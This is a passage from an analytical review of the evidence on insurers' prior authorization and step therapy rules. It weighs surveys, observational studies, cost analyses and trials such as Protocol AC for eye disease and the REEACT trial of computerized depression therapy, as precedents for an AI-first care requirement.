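Ratios like these don't mean much without a baseline. A wait 6.75 times as long is about a week if patients normally collect the drug after one day, but three months if they normally take two weeks. If 10 in 100 patients would have left an unrestricted prescription unfilled, the study implies that about 22 in 100 leave a restricted one unfilled.

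These patients were not randomly assigned to need authorization. Those who needed it were younger, had fewer other illnesses and were more often Black or Hispanic. To adjust for these differences, the researchers used inverse probability weighting. This method gives more weight to patients whose characteristics are unusual for their group, so that the two groups resemble each other on everything the researchers measured.

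Copayments are the main factor that might still distort the comparison. These drugs can cost patients hundreds of dollars, and a plan that requires authorization may also charge more, so some patients may have abandoned their prescriptions because of the price. The team plans to study copayments next, according to NYU Langone Health's *Prior Authorization May Hinder Access to Lifesaving Heart Failure Medications*. Brot and colleagues avoided this problem because their patients paid almost nothing. The heart failure study is weaker evidence of cause, but it is much more recent and concerns drugs that few doctors would call optional.

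### What the surveys add

Surveys of doctors and patients produce the most alarming numbers in this debate. *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers' prior authorization promises* (Henry, 2026) describes the latest American Medical Association (AMA) survey, which covered 1,000 practising physicians. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* draws on a national sample of adults under 65. *When patients step in on prior authorization, care delays rise* (epocrates, 2026) summarizes a JAMA Network Open study in which Thom and colleagues surveyed 997 adults who had recently dealt with prior authorization.

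| Survey | Who answered | Delay | Refusal or abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA (Henry) | 1,000 physicians | 95% say authorization delays necessary care | 79% say patients abandon treatment because of it |
| Commonwealth Fund | 4,589 privately insured adults | 41% of those with an authorization denial say it delayed care | 13% report a denial in the past year, for themselves or a family member |
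| Thom and colleagues (epocrates) | 997 adults with recent experience of authorization | 59% report a delay | 27% report a denial |

The AMA's 79% is a share of doctors, though people often misread it as a share of patients. It combines the doctors who said that patients abandon treatment "sometimes, often, or always", according to the Texas Medical Association's *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*. HealthLeaders reports that in an earlier edition of the survey, 55% of doctors answered "sometimes", 24% "often" and only 3% "always".

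"Sometimes" can describe a very low rate. A practice that handles 40 requests a week handles about 2,000 a year. If one patient in a hundred gave up, a physician there would see 20 cases a year and could truthfully answer "sometimes." Similarly, 26% of physicians said that authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. This shows that doctors believe such events happen, but it doesn't establish how often they happen or what causes them.

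The Commonwealth Fund's survey is a better measure of how common the problem is, because it used a random national sample and asked people about their own households. If 13% had an authorization denial and 41% of those had a delay, about 5% of privately insured adults had care delayed by a denial in their family in a single year. This estimate leaves out people who waited weeks for an approval. On the other hand, only 14.4% of those approached by post and 1.5% of those approached on prepaid mobile phones took part. Angry patients may have been more likely to answer, and weighting by age or income would not fully correct for that.

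Thom and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so their percentages may not hold for the country. Their most useful finding is that 62% of patients had to step in themselves, for instance by calling the insurer or the pharmacy. These patients were more than twice as likely to report a delay. People mostly get involved when a request has already gone wrong, so this doesn't mean patients should stay out of the process.

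The three surveys can reveal things that pharmacy claims leave out, such as an afternoon spent on the phone or a patient's belief that complaining is pointless, but they cannot replace a comparison with patients who faced no rule.

### Why people give up

Patients often learn of the requirement only at the pharmacy, after the doctor has moved on to other patients. Most fill a prescription on the day of the visit, according to NYU Langone Health, and some give up if the pharmacy tells them to come back weeks later. In an industry survey that Brot and colleagues cite, 83% of authorization requests began only after the pharmacy had rejected the claim. They think so many patients end up with no drug because they learn about the paperwork this late and never go back to ask for it or for an alternative.

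Doctors could start the paperwork earlier if they knew that a drug needed it. But in the AMA's survey, 63% said it was difficult to tell whether a drug did, and 27% said the information in their electronic systems was rarely or never accurate. Only 24% had a record system that offered electronic authorization for drugs. Insurers say they are fixing this. Their trade groups reported 6.5 million fewer authorizations in April 2026 and promised real-time electronic decisions by 2027, according to AcademyHealth (2026). However, eight of the companies that signed the underlying pledge declined the technology commitment.

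A request can also stall because nobody is clearly responsible for it. The pharmacist cannot complete the form, the doctor's office may not know that the claim failed, and the payer has nothing to review until a request arrives. Only the patient is certain to know that she has no drug, and she usually knows the least about what to do.

In the Commonwealth Fund's interviews, only about half of the people who had a denial challenged it. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to make one, or didn't know whom to contact. One man trying to get his wife's cancer-related genetic test covered said he had asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers. Among those who challenged an authorization denial and had received a decision, nearly 80% had waited two weeks or more for it. A persistent patient with a flexible job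 can manage this process more easily than someone who can't make calls during her shift.

Finally, doctors may stop prescribing the drug. *Prescription Drug Prior Authorization* (2026), a systematic review, reports that each authorization takes a practice or pharmacy 15 to 64 minutes and costs it $15 to $63. That gives a doctor who thinks the restricted drug is only slightly better a reason to choose another. In the American College of Cardiology's *High Cost of Heart Failure Treatment* (2024), cardiologists write that authorization leads many physicians to avoid prescribing even necessary therapies. This is testimony from people who dislike the rules, but the incentive they describe is real.

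Pharmacy claims miss patients whose doctors avoid prescribing a drug because of a coverage rule. The lottery study includes these patients, because Brot and colleagues counted drug use among everyone in a plan, with or without a prescription. Even this method would miss some of the effect, since a doctor who tires of the forms may stop prescribing the drug to all her patients, including those whose plans would have paid for it at once. Use would then fall among patients both with and without the rule, and the difference between the two groups would understate how many people the rule had deterred.

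## Judging harm to health and costs moved elsewhere

In the Medicare lottery study, about 135 of every 1,000 people who would have used a restricted drug took nothing in its place. Whether any of them became ill as a result is much harder to find out, because pharmacy records show which drugs people collected but not whether their pain eased or their disease got worse. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) reports that nobody has measured what happened to them. Without having to prove it, insurers can assume that most of these people didn't need the drug, and doctors can assume that they did.

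### Two reviews that seem to disagree

*Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), a Johns Hopkins University review of 25 American studies, concluded that prior authorization is associated with harms including worsening disease, preventable hospital admissions, longer hospital stays and, in cancer, lower rates of disease-free survival. Westley's 2019 review for the Washington legislature found 31 studies of step therapy, but only four were rigorous, and none of those four measured patients' health. Westley therefore drew no conclusion about whether step therapy makes people sicker.

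Both reviews can be right, partly because they cover different rules. The Johns Hopkins team included every kind of prior authorization, such as approvals for radiation and for the antibiotics that some patients need before leaving hospital. Westley discarded 39 articles that did not examine step therapy specifically. Patients under step therapy can usually start some treatment straight away, though perhaps a worse one, while patients who need approval for radiation may get no treatment while they wait.

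The Johns Hopkins team also set out to collect evidence of harm. Such a search can show that harm occurs, but it is little help in judging how often the rules do no harm or spare someone an unsuitable drug. They declared no conflicts of interest, though the senior author is also a vice president of a health system whose doctors have to file these requests.

The biggest difference is in the standard of proof. Westley required a credible comparison between patients who faced the rule and similar patients who did not. Of the 27 studies that failed the test, 16 had no comparison group or did not adequately adjust for large differences between the groups. Seven measured something less relevant, such as patients' satisfaction, three had too few responses, and one was an economic model. The Johns Hopkins researchers accepted weaker designs and acknowledged this. Most of their studies were small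 and used existing records, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025).

This choice determines whether one study of antidepressants counts as evidence of serious harm. *The Effect of Formulary Restrictions on Patient and Payer Outcomes* (Park, Raza and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mark and colleagues found step therapy in employer plans was associated with 17% more hospital admissions and 37% more emergency room visits among people taking antidepressants. Westley excluded the study, as anyone applying the stricter standard would have to.

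Park and colleagues were more inclusive, counting results from 59 studies of step therapy and prior authorization. Eleven of the 12 clinical results (92%) were unfavourable, but this count gives small studies the same weight as large ones and includes differences that could easily be due to chance. An earlier review by Happe and colleagues, which Park and colleagues discuss, classed only 36.4% of clinical results as unfavourable. Because the two reviews cover much the same literature and differ so widely, neither percentage is a reliable measure of harm.

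The Johns Hopkins review also had six more years of research to draw on, and some of the newer work is much better. In a study that AcademyHealth describes, Kyle and Keating followed Medicare patients who were already stable on an oral cancer drug when their plan began to require authorization for it. These patients got their next refill about 10 days later on average than similar patients whose plans made no such change, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months were seven times as high. They had already shown that they could take the drug, so the payer had little to learn by interrupting it. But even this study measured only refills, not what happened to the cancer.

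Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that, in the Johns Hopkins review, cancer patients who started treatment one to three weeks late had worse control of their disease and lower survival. This evidence is harder to interpret because insurers may take longer over complicated cases, which tend to turn out worse anyway. The review also found that lifting restrictions on psychiatric and addiction drugs increased the number of people who started treatment and reduced relapses. AcademyHealth reports mixed results for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. One study found that prescriptions rose after state Medicaid programmes dropped their requirements, but a larger analysis of 23 states found no substantial change overall.

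The case for harm is more convincing for anticoagulants, which prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The AMA's *Don't fall for these myths on prior authorization* cites research in which reduced access to newer anticoagulants led to higher risks of death and stroke. The association chose its examples to support its own case, but strokes are an expected result of going without a drug that prevents them. In the Medicare lottery study, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues found that restrictions deterred fewer people from taking anticoagulants than from taking most other classes of drugs, so few patients may be at risk even if the danger to each is large.

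### When the first drug fails

The best evidence that a fail-first rule can disrupt treatment comes from people with bipolar disorder in Maine. In July 2003, the state's Medicaid programme began to require new patients to try a preferred drug at full dose for at least two weeks, unless their doctor documented why the patient needed a different one. *Effects of Prior Authorization on Medication Discontinuation Among Medicaid Beneficiaries* (Zhang, Adams and colleagues, 2009) compared 946 people who started treatment under the rule with 1,014 who had started a year earlier. It then compared the change in Maine with the change over the same period in New Hampshire. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both states.

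The researchers counted a patient as stopping if she went at least 30 days without any bipolar drug. The rule made no difference in the first month of treatment. After that, patients under the rule stopped at 2.28 times the rate expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.52).

Step therapy depends on patients who do badly on the first drug moving to the second. If that had happened in Maine, more patients would have switched drugs under the rule, but Zhang and colleagues found no increase. They suggest that most of the savings may have come from people who stopped treatment altogether. An AI-first requirement similarly depends on people going on to human care when the AI fails them.

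The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. New Hampshire's groups had only 133 people each. By day 250, the share who had stopped treatment was 10 percentage points higher than a year earlier in Maine and 6 points lower in New Hampshire, a gap of 16 points. New Hampshire's 6 points represent about eight patients, so more than a third of the gap depends on them. Without New Hampshire as a comparison, Maine's 10-point rise remains, but we can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

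The same team had found a similar but smaller effect among people with schizophrenia in Maine, whose rate of interrupted treatment rose by 29%. *Medicaid Prescription Drug Policies and Medication Access and Continuity* notes that this earlier study found no cost savings for those patients. For bipolar disorder, the state saved about $27 per patient over eight months, before subtracting the cost of handling requests, which earlier research put at about $20 each. If a psychiatric admission costs $8,100, one extra admission for every 300 patients would cancel the saving. Zhang and colleagues did not measure admissions, so their study can't show whether this happened. They infer the danger from other research, in which people with bipolar disorder who stopped treatment early had more relapses, hospital stays and suicides.

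Arthritis patients in step therapy plans also took their drugs less consistently, according to research sponsored by the drug maker Eli Lilly and described in HMP Global Learning Network's *The Impact of Step Therapy on Patient Care* (2019). The researchers used insurance claims to follow 3,993 people with rheumatoid arthritis and 1,713 with psoriatic arthritis for a year after their first claim for an injectable biologic, a type of drug that can slow joint damage. In plans with step therapy, the odds of taking the drug as prescribed were 19% lower for rheumatoid arthritis and 29% lower for psoriatic arthritis.

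These results compare odds, not percentages of patients. If half of the patients in other plans took the drug consistently, the results imply that about 45% and 42% did in the step therapy plans. The odds of effective treatment were also lower, by 19% and 27%. The researchers judged effectiveness from claims, not joint examinations, and their definition included adherence, so this result largely repeats the adherence finding.

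The arthritis study included only patients who eventually got a biologic, so it may understate the harm by leaving out people who gave up during the earlier steps. It may also overstate the harm, because a step that comes before the biologic doesn't obviously explain why patients take the biologic less reliably afterwards. Repeated requests for approval could explain this, but so could higher copayments in the same plans.

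### Where the savings go

A payer can save money on a drug and lose it again on clinic visits or hospital stays. Georgia's Medicaid programme did so for some of its sickest patients in the 1990s. Farley, Cline and colleagues (2008), in *Retrospective assessment of Medicaid step-therapy prior authorization policy for atypical antipsychotic medications*, compared Georgia, which had introduced step therapy for the newer antipsychotics of the time, with Mississippi, which had not. (Anyone who checks this in Westley should know that the review swaps the settings of the Georgia and Maine studies.)

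For each patient with schizophrenia, the rule cut monthly spending on newer antipsychotics by $19.62 and raised spending on older ones by $2.20. Spending on outpatient care rose by $31.59. On these three items together, Georgia spent $14.17 more per patient each month than it would have without the rule.

People who cite this result against step therapy often leave out the programme's overall drug savings. Georgia saved about $7 million on newer antipsychotics across all Medicaid patients over 11 months. The schizophrenia group had about 5,200 patients, so their extra outpatient care cost roughly $1.8 million. Georgia probably still saved money overall, unless costs also rose a good deal among other patients. It could have kept much of the saving and avoided much of the extra cost by exempting people with schizophrenia.

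It is also unclear whether the extra outpatient spending reflects harm. Some of it may have paid for crises, and some for routine visits to adjust a new drug. Hospital admissions would be a better sign of harm, but the study could not measure them precisely. Spending on inpatient psychiatric care was an estimated 4% higher under the rule, plus or minus about 27 percentage points. Westley reports this as no difference, which is statistically correct, but the data are also compatible with a large increase.

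Researchers have studied pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain and fibromyalgia, more often than most restricted drugs. Plans that restrict it usually want patients to try gabapentin, a cheaper generic that works in a similar way. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of policies restricting access to pregabalin* (Stacey, Liss and colleagues, 2017) included eight studies. The table shows how the restrictions affected the total cost of treating the patients' pain conditions, and leaves out a simulation and a study of mail-order rules.

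| Rule | Patients | Effect on disease-related costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | Medicaid | $418 higher per patient per year |
| Prior authorization | Commercial plans, 2005–2007 | No significant difference |
| Prior authorization | Commercial plans, 2007–2012 | No significant difference |
| Step therapy | Commercial plan, under 65 | $859 higher per patient per year |
| Step therapy | Medicare Advantage, 65 and over | No significant difference |
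| Step therapy, before and after it began | Medicare plans | Lower at first, then rising |

Several of the review's authors worked for Pfizer, which makes pregabalin, and Pfizer and the insurer Humana jointly paid for the two studies that compared step therapy plans with unrestricted ones. Pfizer stood to benefit from evidence that restricting its drug raises costs, but the six studies in the review did not consistently show this. They also offered little evidence that restrictions save payers money, since only one found lower costs, and the reduction was temporary.

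The $859 result should be treated with some caution. Stacey and colleagues also report that these patients' health costs for all conditions rose significantly, by $1,222. In Westley's table of the same study, only medical costs rose significantly. Total costs, including drugs, were 13.8% higher, but this increase fell just short of statistical significance.

Stacey and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that patients who cannot get pregabalin end up on opioids. In one study of prior authorization, 64.6% of fibromyalgia patients in restricted plans used opioids, compared with 57.9% in unrestricted plans. But another study followed prescriptions over time and found that opioid use fell after step therapy began, in both Medicare and commercial plans. (The commercial change is called an increase in the review's discussion section, which contradicts its results.) Opioid use fell further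 after the Medicare plans dropped the rule, so something else was probably causing the decline. The link to opioids deserves more research, but it is too weak to use as an argument against step therapy.

Park and colleagues looked at 20 studies that measured medical or total costs as well as drug costs. Both pharmacy and total costs fell in only four. In nine others, the plan saved on drugs but medical or total costs rose. Most of the remaining studies found no drug savings. These counts of studies cannot show whether payers lose money overall, but a payer that reports only its drug savings leaves out medical costs, where a loss is most likely to appear.

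Prior authorization can reduce total spending when the target is narrow enough. Medicare began requiring it for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency ambulance rides, a service with well-documented misuse. In a study of 1.7 million beneficiaries that AcademyHealth describes, spending on those rides fell by 77% and total Medicare spending fell by 2.4% per beneficiary. The researchers found no worsening in the measures of health and access they tracked. Many of the lost rides were presumably unnecessary, but a payer cannot assume the same about a drug that a doctor has prescribed for schizophrenia.

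### Sicker patients, sponsors and missing comparisons

Some of the most upsetting figures come from studies without a comparison group. *National perspectives of barriers by insurance and pharmacy benefit managers* covers 113 children and teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease, which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. It records harm in 65 of the 109 cases where that information was available, and a hospital stay in 23. But children ill enough to need these drugs sometimes go into hospital even when the insurer pays at once. The study compares the children only with one another, so it cannot show how many of the 23 would have stayed out of hospital under a different plan. Doctors and insurers can still use the cases to see where to look for harm.

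A comparison group solves the problem only if its members are about as ill as the people under the rule. Suppose that 30% of very sick people and 10% of everyone else are admitted to hospital each year. If 40% of a restrictive plan's members are very sick, 18% of its members will be admitted. If only 20% of an unrestricted plan's members are very sick, 14% of its members will be admitted. The restrictive plan then appears to raise admissions by more than a quarter, even though the rule had no effect. This could easily happen in practice, because a plan or state with many expensive patients has more reason to restrict their drugs.

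Researchers adjust for differences in illness, but insurance claims record a diagnosis more reliably than its severity. Those differences can hide a rule's harm as well as exaggerate it. In the New York study of heart failure drugs, the patients who needed authorization were younger and had fewer other illnesses, so an unadjusted comparison might have made the rule look safer than it was.

Industry funding affects much of this literature. Drug makers sell the products that these rules restrict, and they paid for the arthritis study and much of the pregabalin research. Westley lists Pfizer as the only funder of the Georgia study. The same review cites a 2018 Cochrane analysis, which found that research funded by drug and device companies tends to report more favourable results and conclusions than other research. A company can also choose not to study a drug if it expects to find that step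 therapy does no harm, and readers can't detect this by checking the methods of published studies.

Funding does not explain every result, however, because the Maine bipolar study found one of the clearest effects with no money from drug makers or insurers. Insurers would benefit from the opposite result, and they hold better data than anyone else, since they can follow the same patient's prescriptions, clinic visits and hospital bills for years. If they found in their records that patients did just as well under step therapy, they would have a good reason to publish that finding.

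### How far the rules depart from guidelines

Because harm is hard to measure, some researchers instead compare payers' written policies with medical guidelines. The best-known figure comes from *Variation in use and content of prescription drug step therapy protocols*, which looked at ten diseases and found that 55.6% of step therapy protocols were stricter than the guidelines. It also found that 6.1% were less strict, and that 4.2% required patients to try drugs that the guidelines did not include. The study was done by researchers at Tufts Medical Center and the drug maker Genentech, which paid for it, according to Citeline's *Step Therapy*.

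More recent work from Tufts raises doubts about whether guidelines influence these policies much. In *Alignment of Commercial Health Plan Specialty Drug Utilization Management Criteria*, Rucker, Beinfeld and colleagues (2024) examined 2,899 coverage decisions by large commercial plans. They called a guideline favourable if it recommended a drug as broadly as the FDA's approved label does, and unfavourable if its recommendation was narrower. Plans added restrictions beyond the label in 67% of decisions with an unfavourable guideline and 63% of those with a favourable one. If plans were following the guidelines, they would mostly restrict drugs with unfavourable ones.

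The National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies support, funded this work. Even so, the comparison is hard to dismiss, because it also counts 298 decisions in which plans were too generous, adding no restriction even though the guideline was narrower than the label.

Another Tufts study, *US commercial health plan use of corticosteroids in step therapy protocols*, examined policies in force in August 2024. Corticosteroids are cheap anti-inflammatory drugs that can cause serious side effects with long use. Among policies for drugs whose labels do not call for steroids first, 43.1% included steroids as a step. That figure overstates how common the practice is, because the researchers looked only at drugs for which at least one plan had such a step. Most of the policies let patients fail on something else instead, so only about 9% required a steroid. Plans were more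 likely to include steroids where guidelines strongly recommended them, which suggests that some of these steps are reasonable.

In the same study, only 3.8% of the policies with a steroid step defined treatment failure, and only 7.9% specified a dose. A doctor whose patient has taken a low dose for three weeks cannot tell from most of these policies whether the patient has completed the step. Joy and Mire's request for clear definitions of failure seems to have had little effect on these plans.

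Insurers' policies differ most starkly from clinical guidelines on inflammatory bowel disease. Specialists used to start with older drugs, but for moderate to severe disease they now favour using a biologic early to bring the disease under control. Anderson, Anand and Feuerstein (2024), in *Insurance Companies' Poor Adherence to Guidelines*, searched for the policies of the 50 largest insurers and found public ones from 34. Agreement with the guidelines ranged from 5.8% to 58.8%. Only about 15% of the policies (five insurers) allowed any biologic as the first treatment for Crohn's disease, and about 18% (six insurers) did for ulcerative colitis.

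An audit of 2017 policies had found even less agreement, with 98% of plans inconsistent with the guidelines for ulcerative colitis and 90% for Crohn's disease. However, *Advanced Therapies for Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, which reports those figures, also cites a study in which patients eventually got 93.4% of the specialty drugs that doctors prescribed, mostly for approved uses. A strict policy may therefore delay a patient's drug by weeks more often than it keeps her from getting it, though such a delay can matter in a disease that damages the bowel.

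The drugs patients take can also differ from those the policies require. *Real-World Use of Biologics in Crohn's Disease* used insurance claims from Virginia to follow newly diagnosed patients. Of those who took a single biologic, 90.8% took the one their plan preferred, but the older drugs they had tried beforehand often did not match the plan's required steps. Doctors may have won exceptions, or the plans may not have enforced their own rules. Insurers seem to have more control over which biologic patients receive than over what they try first, so an audit of written policies will tend to overstate the burden.

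A departure from guidelines does not prove harm. Guideline committees mainly consider which treatment works best, while a payer must also consider whether a small advantage justifies a large difference in price. But such departures do weaken the defence that step therapy reflects medical evidence. A payer that makes this claim should be able to cite the evidence, especially where the specialists who reviewed it reached a different conclusion.

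### Grading the claims

The grades below apply to drug coverage rules in the United States. A claim is well supported if good comparisons or several independent sources agree on it. It is plausible if the evidence points one way but has a serious weakness, and unproven if the evidence is missing or contradictory.

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions reduce use of the restricted drug | Well supported | The Medicare lottery study, and 42 of 46 results in Park and colleagues |
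| Restrictions usually reduce spending on drugs | Well supported | The lottery study and most other studies agree, though pregabalin is an exception |
| Many written policies are stricter than guidelines | Well supported | Audits of different diseases agree, including some without an evident industry sponsor |
| Fail-first rules lead some people with serious mental illness to stop treatment | Plausible | Two comparisons found it, but both come from one state |
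| Delays and refusals harm some patients with cancer or a high risk of stroke | Plausible | The mechanism is clear, but most studies cannot rule out differences in illness |
| Some of the savings on drugs return as other medical costs | Plausible | Georgia's schizophrenia patients fit this pattern, but the pregabalin results conflict |
| Step therapy makes patients' health worse on average | Unproven | None of the rigorous studies in Westley measured health |
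| Step therapy is safe on average | Unproven | The same gap |
| Step therapy reduces total health spending | Unproven | Few studies found it, and the ambulance result concerns a different kind of rule |

The two claims about average health have the same grade, but a payer that requires a step bears more of the burden of proof, because it chose to change patients' treatment and can see what happens next in its own claims data. The Johns Hopkins researchers propose national quality measures that would use those data to follow patients after a delay or denial. Until payers publish such results, they have no good basis for telling patients that a required step is harmless.

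## When starting with the cheaper treatment is safe

Few researchers have compared patients who start on a cheaper treatment with similar patients who go straight to the costlier one. The best example is a trial of eye injections, in which patients who started on the cheaper drug saw about as well over two years as those who started on the costlier one.

### Bevacizumab first for diabetic eye disease

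Diabetic macular edema is swelling at the center of the retina, caused by diabetes damaging the blood vessels there. It blurs vision and can lead to blindness without treatment. Doctors reduce the swelling by injecting anti-VEGF drugs into the eye. One of these drugs, bevacizumab (Avastin), costs far less than aflibercept (Eylea) but lacks aflibercept's FDA approval for the condition. The retina specialist Chirag Jhaveri said at a meeting that insurers increasingly make doctors use bevacizumab first, according to Healio's *Outcomes similar for aflibercept alone vs. bevacizumab first in center-involved DME* (2022).

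Doctors had reason to worry about this. In an earlier trial, eyes with vision of 20/50 or worse gained an average of 18.1 letters on an eye chart (five letters per line) with aflibercept but only 13.3 with bevacizumab, the drug insurers preferred, according to AJMC's *Which DME Drug to Try First?* (2022). Jhaveri and his colleagues ran a second trial, Protocol AC, to find out whether a timely switch could make up the difference.

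They randomly assigned 312 eyes, belonging to 270 adults, to receive either aflibercept throughout or bevacizumab first. Most eyes got an injection every four weeks for 24 weeks, after which doctors could space the injections out. From week 12, an eye on bevacizumab moved to aflibercept if it met every part of a rule, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2022) and AJMC describe:

- The center of the retina was still swollen beyond the trial's threshold.
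- The eye had received bevacizumab at each of the last two visits.
- Compared with each of those visits, vision had improved by no more than four letters and the swelling had shrunk by no more than 10%.
- Vision was still 20/50 or worse before week 24, or 20/32 or worse from week 24 onwards.

An eye that was still improving on either measure stayed on bevacizumab, however poor its vision was. Jhaveri's team made the vision threshold for switching easier to meet at week 24 because some patients improve a little on bevacizumab and then plateau, and the team wanted to see if switching would help them further.

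Over the two years, vision averaged 15.0 letters better than at the start in the aflibercept group and 14.0 letters better in the bevacizumab-first group. The difference, a fifth of a line on the eye chart, was not statistically significant. Doctors switched 70% of the eyes in the bevacizumab-first group to aflibercept. Patients had still improved during their first weeks on the cheaper drug, according to the National Eye Institute's *A type of ‘step therapy’ is an effective strategy* (2022). The aflibercept group had better results during the first year, but the other group then caught up. Patients who started with bevacizumab also needed about 1.5 more injections on average, which is a burden because the drugs are injected into the eye.

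Among patients who had only one eye enrolled in the trial, 52% of the aflibercept group and 36% of the bevacizumab-first group had a serious adverse event. The difference may be due to chance, since most of the bevacizumab-first group later received aflibercept too, but there is no sign here that the cheaper drug endangered anyone.

The trial had no group that stayed on bevacizumab throughout, so it can't show how much the switched eyes benefited from the new drug and how much from further months of treatment.

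Starting with bevacizumab saved money even though most eyes switched to aflibercept. Hutton, Glassman and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-effectiveness of Aflibercept Monotherapy vs Bevacizumab First Followed by Aflibercept If Needed*, put the two-year cost of starting with bevacizumab at $13,929 per patient, compared with $26,504 for aflibercept alone. They estimated that using aflibercept from the start would cost about $837,000 for each additional year of healthy life, more than eight times their benchmark of $100,000.

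These savings assume that patients on either drug are treated as intensively as in the trial. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Treatments for Diabetic Macular Edema*, Leung, Grewal and colleagues (2025) used a model to compare the trial's bevacizumab-first regimen with ordinary practice. The trial's regimen produced better vision but cost society 14% more over two years, because it involved more treatment. The result calls for some caution, since the economics committee of a retina specialists' society that campaigns against step therapy took part in the work. Still, a payer that requires bevacizumab first without matching the trial's intensity of treatment is not using the regimen found to be safe in Protocol AC.

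Insurers' rules differ from the trial's. A critical review by clinicians in the trade magazine Retina Today reports that insurers often require three monthly injections of bevacizumab before they will approve a switch, which is similar to the trial's 12 weeks. But some insurers make the patient start again if any of the three injections falls outside a window of four to six weeks. A patient who misses a visit because she is in hospital could spend several more months on a drug that isn't working. The review also cites a study in which nearly 60% of authorization requests for anti-VEGF drugs delayed treatment, although insurers eventually approved 96% of them.

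The first step can also become unavailable. Pharmacies have to repackage bevacizumab into small doses for the eye, and in 2024 a supplier that did 45% of this work in the United States stopped. Retina Today reports that at the worst point, many patients went untreated because their plans required a drug their doctors often couldn't get.

### Humana's rule for macular degeneration

Protocol AC tested a switching rule in a trial. *Macular Degeneration Drug Prescribing Patterns After Step Therapy Introduction in Medicare Advantage*, by Angela Liu and colleagues, is the best source on what happens when an insurer imposes a similar step. In 2019, Medicare began letting Medicare Advantage insurers use step therapy for drugs that doctors administer. Humana made bevacizumab the first step for wet macular degeneration, another disease of the central retina, while Aetna and UnitedHealthcare did not.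 Bevacizumab costs about a tenth as much as its rivals, and in trials of macular degeneration it worked about as well. The researchers call this a best-case scenario for saving money through step therapy.

In a 20% sample of Medicare Advantage records from 2017 to 2019, the share of Humana's patients who started on bevacizumab rose from 61.2% to 69.2%, while the share at the other two insurers barely changed, from 63.5% to 63.7%. The rule therefore changed the first drug for only about 8 in 100 of Humana's patients. Most of the others would have started on bevacizumab anyway, and about 30% of Humana's patients still started on a drug it did not prefer. Their doctors may have won exceptions or not known about the rule, and some patients may have paid for the drug themselves.

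The researchers found no rise in switching away from bevacizumab that they could attribute to Humana's rule. They would expect a rise if the rule had started many people on a drug that failed them. Humana's patients who started on bevacizumab did switch more often in 2019, but so did patients at the other insurers. Compared with those patients, Humana's switched at 0.86 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.06). The researchers estimate that Humana saved $1.9 million in 2019, or 11.8% of its spending on these drugs.

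This is only partly reassuring. Of every 69 patients who started on bevacizumab under the rule, about 61 would probably have done so without it. If the other 8 switched 50% more often than the rest, the overall switching rate would rise by less than 6%, which is within the study's margin of error. Switching is also an ambiguous measure, because a patient who stays on bevacizumab may be doing well, or her doctor may have given up on getting anything else approved. The records can't show which, because they contain no eyesight measurements and cover each patient for at most a year under the rule.

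The same study also found that switching rose to 2.64 times the expected rate (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 4.96) among Humana patients who started on aflibercept. The plan may have covered the first injection and then enforced the rule, which would have moved some people off a drug that was working, but the study doesn't establish the reason. Its finding of no increase in switching applies to people who started on the preferred drug, and citations of that finding should say so.

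Humana's rule also required something that many doctors already chose. Traditional Medicare cannot use step therapy for these drugs. *Access to Intravitreal Anti-VEGF Drugs in Persons with Medicare Advantage* (Chan, Repka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% of traditional Medicare patients who had anti-VEGF injections were still treated mainly with repackaged bevacizumab, compared with 60% in Medicare Advantage. Starting with the cheaper drug and then switching is also common. The trade magazine Retinal Physician reports an analysis of Medicare data in which 54% of patients with wet macular degeneration began with bevacizumab and 26% had switched within a year.

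### Computerized therapy for depression

The closest precedent for an AI tier is stepped care in mental health services. Most patients start on a low-intensity treatment, such as guided self-help, and move up to a therapist if they do not improve. England's public talking therapy service works this way, and national guidelines there have recommended computerized cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as an early step for depression.

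Stepped care does better than usual care on average. But to show that patients lose nothing by starting with the cheaper treatment, researchers would have to compare stepped care with sending everyone straight to a therapist. Hill, Kuyken and Richards (2014), in *Developing stepped care treatment for depression (STEPS)*, noted that no trial had tested whether stepped care achieves equivalent results more efficiently, although services had adopted it on that assumption.

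The REEACT trial examined the software itself. Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*, randomly assigned 691 adults with depression from 83 general practices in England to usual care from their GP, either alone or with one of two online courses. Beating the Blues was a commercial program with eight sessions of about 50 minutes, and MoodGYM was a free program with six sessions. Both had done well in trials run by their developers. Technicians phoned the patients every week to encourage them and solve computer problems.

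Most patients hardly used the programs. About four in five logged in at least once, but the median number of sessions completed was two for Beating the Blues and one for MoodGYM. Of those who started, 18% finished Beating the Blues and 16% finished MoodGYM. After four months, 50% of the Beating the Blues group and 49% of the MoodGYM group were still depressed, compared with 44% of those who received only usual care. These differences could easily be due to chance, and nearly a quarter of patients had dropped out of the study by then. MoodGYM patients were doing somewhat better than the usual care group at 12 months, but there was no clear difference at 24 months.

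Gilbody and colleagues blame the disappointing results on low use rather than the content of the courses. Patients told the researchers that they found it hard to keep logging on while depressed and wanted more support from a clinician. Knowles, Lovell and colleagues interviewed 36 of the patients for *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care* (2015). Some could not accept therapy without human contact, while others liked the anonymity and flexibility. An optional program suits the second group well, but a compulsory one would also apply to people who cannot accept therapy without human contact.

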